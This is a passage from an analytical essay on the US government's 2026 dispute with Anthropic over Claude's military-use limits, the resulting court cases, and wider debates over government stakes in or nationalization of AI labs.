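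A contract clause is also easier to remove than a model's behavior. A model trained to refuse certain requests will go on refusing them after the lawyers delete the clause, so the government would have to order the lab to train a new version. jhallard notes that it is unclear whether the act lets officials order a new product, even one they can define precisely, like a ventilator. A lab might also argue that forcing it to change what its model writes is compelled speech. No court settled these questions in Anthropic's case, because the government didn't carry out the threat.

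The government has already used the Defense Production Act for a milder purpose in AI. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to require developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The ban and the lawsuits

On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks the same day. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk," and three days later his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Defense contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work.

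The threat treated Claude as essential and the ban treated it as dangerous, but the two are consistent if the Pentagon wanted the model without Anthropic's limits and saw those limits as the danger.

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. She ruled for Anthropic on every claim except that Trump had exceeded his authority, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

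On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic said this meant hostile acts, such as a foreign government hiding malicious code. The majority held that motive didn't matter and that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

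Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, shares this concern. Its members have an interest in controlling their license terms, but the ruling does seem to cover openly stated restrictions as well as secret ones.

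The Washington ruling is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Morse bases that prediction on a small number of cases, the three major ones since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

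The Pentagon meanwhile replaced Claude, though more slowly than planned. The 180 days ended on September 2, and that month the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells software that lets customers switch between models, so it has a reason to describe switching as easy.

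### Did Anthropic successfully refuse?

Anthropic kept its limits, and its business grew quickly despite the ban. It could afford to refuse because the government accounted for less than 1 percent of its revenue. McDonnell could hardly have stayed in business after a similar refusal in 1962.

The Pentagon punished Anthropic but did not force it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, and turned to Anthropic's competitors instead. It is unclear how much freedom this gave the Pentagon. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement also rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it rejected from Anthropic. The dispute may then have been partly about who interprets the limits and whether the supplier can enforce them.

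Anthropic could refuse without a showdown over compulsion because it had competitors. If no other lab had been able or willing to do the work, the Pentagon would have had much more reason to carry out its threat. At first, the Pentagon seems to have had difficulty doing without Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the military had used Anthropic's model to help identify targets in Iran despite the ban. The Cairo Review essay also cites reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

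The government had more power in June, when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the essay, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards but gave no specifics. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions, yet it withdrew both models.

The amounts at stake help explain why Anthropic resisted in February but complied in June. Suppose a lab sells $70 billion a year, including $0.7 billion to the government and $7 billion to companies that also work for the Pentagon. If the government bans the lab's models from Pentagon work, the lab loses the $0.7 billion and part of the $7 billion. If the government bars those companies from doing any business with the lab, the lab could lose the full $7.7 billion. If the government orders the lab to withdraw its main models, the lab could lose most of the $70 billion.

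Constantin reports that another June measure, a presidential memo, requires military suppliers to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on. A lab that sells to the military could still write limits into its contract, but it would have trouble enforcing them by changing the model. It could also need permission to fix a fault it finds.

### Private agreements and early warnings

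Most dealings between the labs and the government in 2026 were less hostile and less public. A June executive order rejected a licensing system and created a voluntary arrangement under which labs can give officials access to new models 30 days before release. But the Cairo Review essay reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access and regular consultation. A lab that fears an order like the one against Fable 5 may not feel free to decline.

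*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. The secrecy may be justified, since publishing a safeguard can help people defeat it. But it leaves the public with less information than even the Pentagon's heavily redacted contracts did, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies proposed the measures or the government imposed them.

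The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the administration sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. A task force has no power over a company unless a law or contract grants it, but this one could coordinate the agencies that have such power.

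The labs also volunteer secrets to the government. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Telling the government first gives it an advantage, because the intelligence agencies that help defend networks also break into foreign ones. But it is not in itself a sign of state control, since security researchers often warn the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. When the statement was released, the Pentagon still officially considered Anthropic a supply chain risk.

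### Federal stakes in technology companies

The government has also begun to buy shares in companies it considers strategic. When it took its 10 percent of Intel in August 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. A month earlier, the Pentagon had agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them. The Pentagon also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. The price guarantee probably affects the company's decisions more than the shares do, because it makes otherwise unprofitable production worthwhile.

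Officials and senators have raised similar ideas for AI labs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that senior officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about shares or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included "potential nationalization" in a draft bill as a possible response to superintelligence.

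A small stake would add little to the government's control. France didn't get the merger it wanted even though it held 46 percent of Dassault. The Commerce Department got two Anthropic models withdrawn without owning any shares. A stake would mainly give the government a share of the profits. It could also make the government a less impartial regulator, since an order delaying a model would lower the value of its investment, and an order against a competitor might raise it.

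### For and against public ownership

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over the labs and pay their owners nothing. He regards this as a question of sovereignty, because a few wealthy people control a technology that some of their own researchers say could kill everyone, and the public has no say in what they build. His argument resembles Galbraith's complaint that weapons makers exercised public power while claiming the privileges of private business.

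The Defense Production Act, which Ackerman suggests using, wouldn't support this plan. Its original powers to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorized it. Congress could pass a new law, but the owners would still have a strong claim to compensation because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

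Ackerman objects that the labs are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalization would put them under the government that runs it. Public ownership would give voters more say only if Congress or some other body could supervise the labs, including their secret work.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, rejects both full nationalization and partial government stakes. He calls partial stakes "soft" nationalization, using the term more narrowly than Convergence Analysis does. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that a government with a share in AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

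In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon could replace Claude only because several labs had independently built good models, which gives Thierer some support. His alternatives would be fairer to the companies than improvised orders. But a general tax or safety rule doesn't settle what happens if the military needs a model and its maker refuses to provide it.

### Would a lab's skills survive a takeover?

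jhallard raises a more practical objection. A government can seize computers and install a new board, but much of what makes a leading lab successful is in the heads of a small number of researchers. They know which experiments are worth trying and why earlier ones failed, and often nobody has written this down. Many are rich enough to quit, and in California an employer generally can't stop them from joining a competitor.

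In the essay's scenario, the government takes control of a lab in steps. It first demands an existing model without the lab's limits and gets it, but within a year the model is out of date. It then compels the lab to retrain a newer model so that it stops refusing military requests. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior people leave. Investors grow nervous, and the government guarantees the lab's bills in return for board seats. Customers drift to competitors, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

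The evidence for this thought experiment is mixed. Meta hired top researchers with enormous pay packages but had not caught up with the leading labs when jhallard wrote, which suggests that a successful team is hard to reassemble. But Rolls-Royce kept making advanced engines after Britain nationalized it in 1971, although its engineers had fewer places to go than AI researchers do. The financial part of the scenario has not happened to Anthropic, which raised huge sums despite its dispute with the Pentagon, though the government never forced it to retrain a model.

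jhallard also explains how the objection could weaken. The labs are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may fall apart under pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated research system would be much easier to control. Officials can replace executives or threaten them with legal action, and the software can't resign. A patient government might therefore gain more control by waiting than by acting now.

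### Signs that a lab has become a state organ

Galbraith's marks would miss much of this, because they mostly concern sales, capital and accounts. For an AI lab, the following would be better evidence:

1. Officials order the lab to supply a model after it has refused, and it has to comply. Losing a contract for refusing is not enough.
2. The lab has finished a model but can't release it until officials agree, and there are no published criteria or right of appeal.
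3. Officials choose or remove the lab's executives, directors or leading researchers.
4. The government decides how the lab divides its computing power between public and commercial work. The share of computing used for government work would also reveal heavy use at a nominal price, which the dependence ratio misses.
5. The government guarantees the lab's debts or computing contracts, so that taxpayers bear its losses.
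6. The lab's most important research is secret, even from some of its own directors.
7. All the leading labs adopt the same restrictions, or drop them, at the government's request.

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came close to the second sign, but it was temporary. Some of the other signs would be publicly visible. A publicly traded company has to tell investors about large loan guarantees and changes of leadership, and a lab that refused a compulsory order would probably go to court. Secret research would be harder to detect, though outsiders might notice that a lab had stopped publishing in some field or had begun to require security clearances in its advertisements for research jobs.
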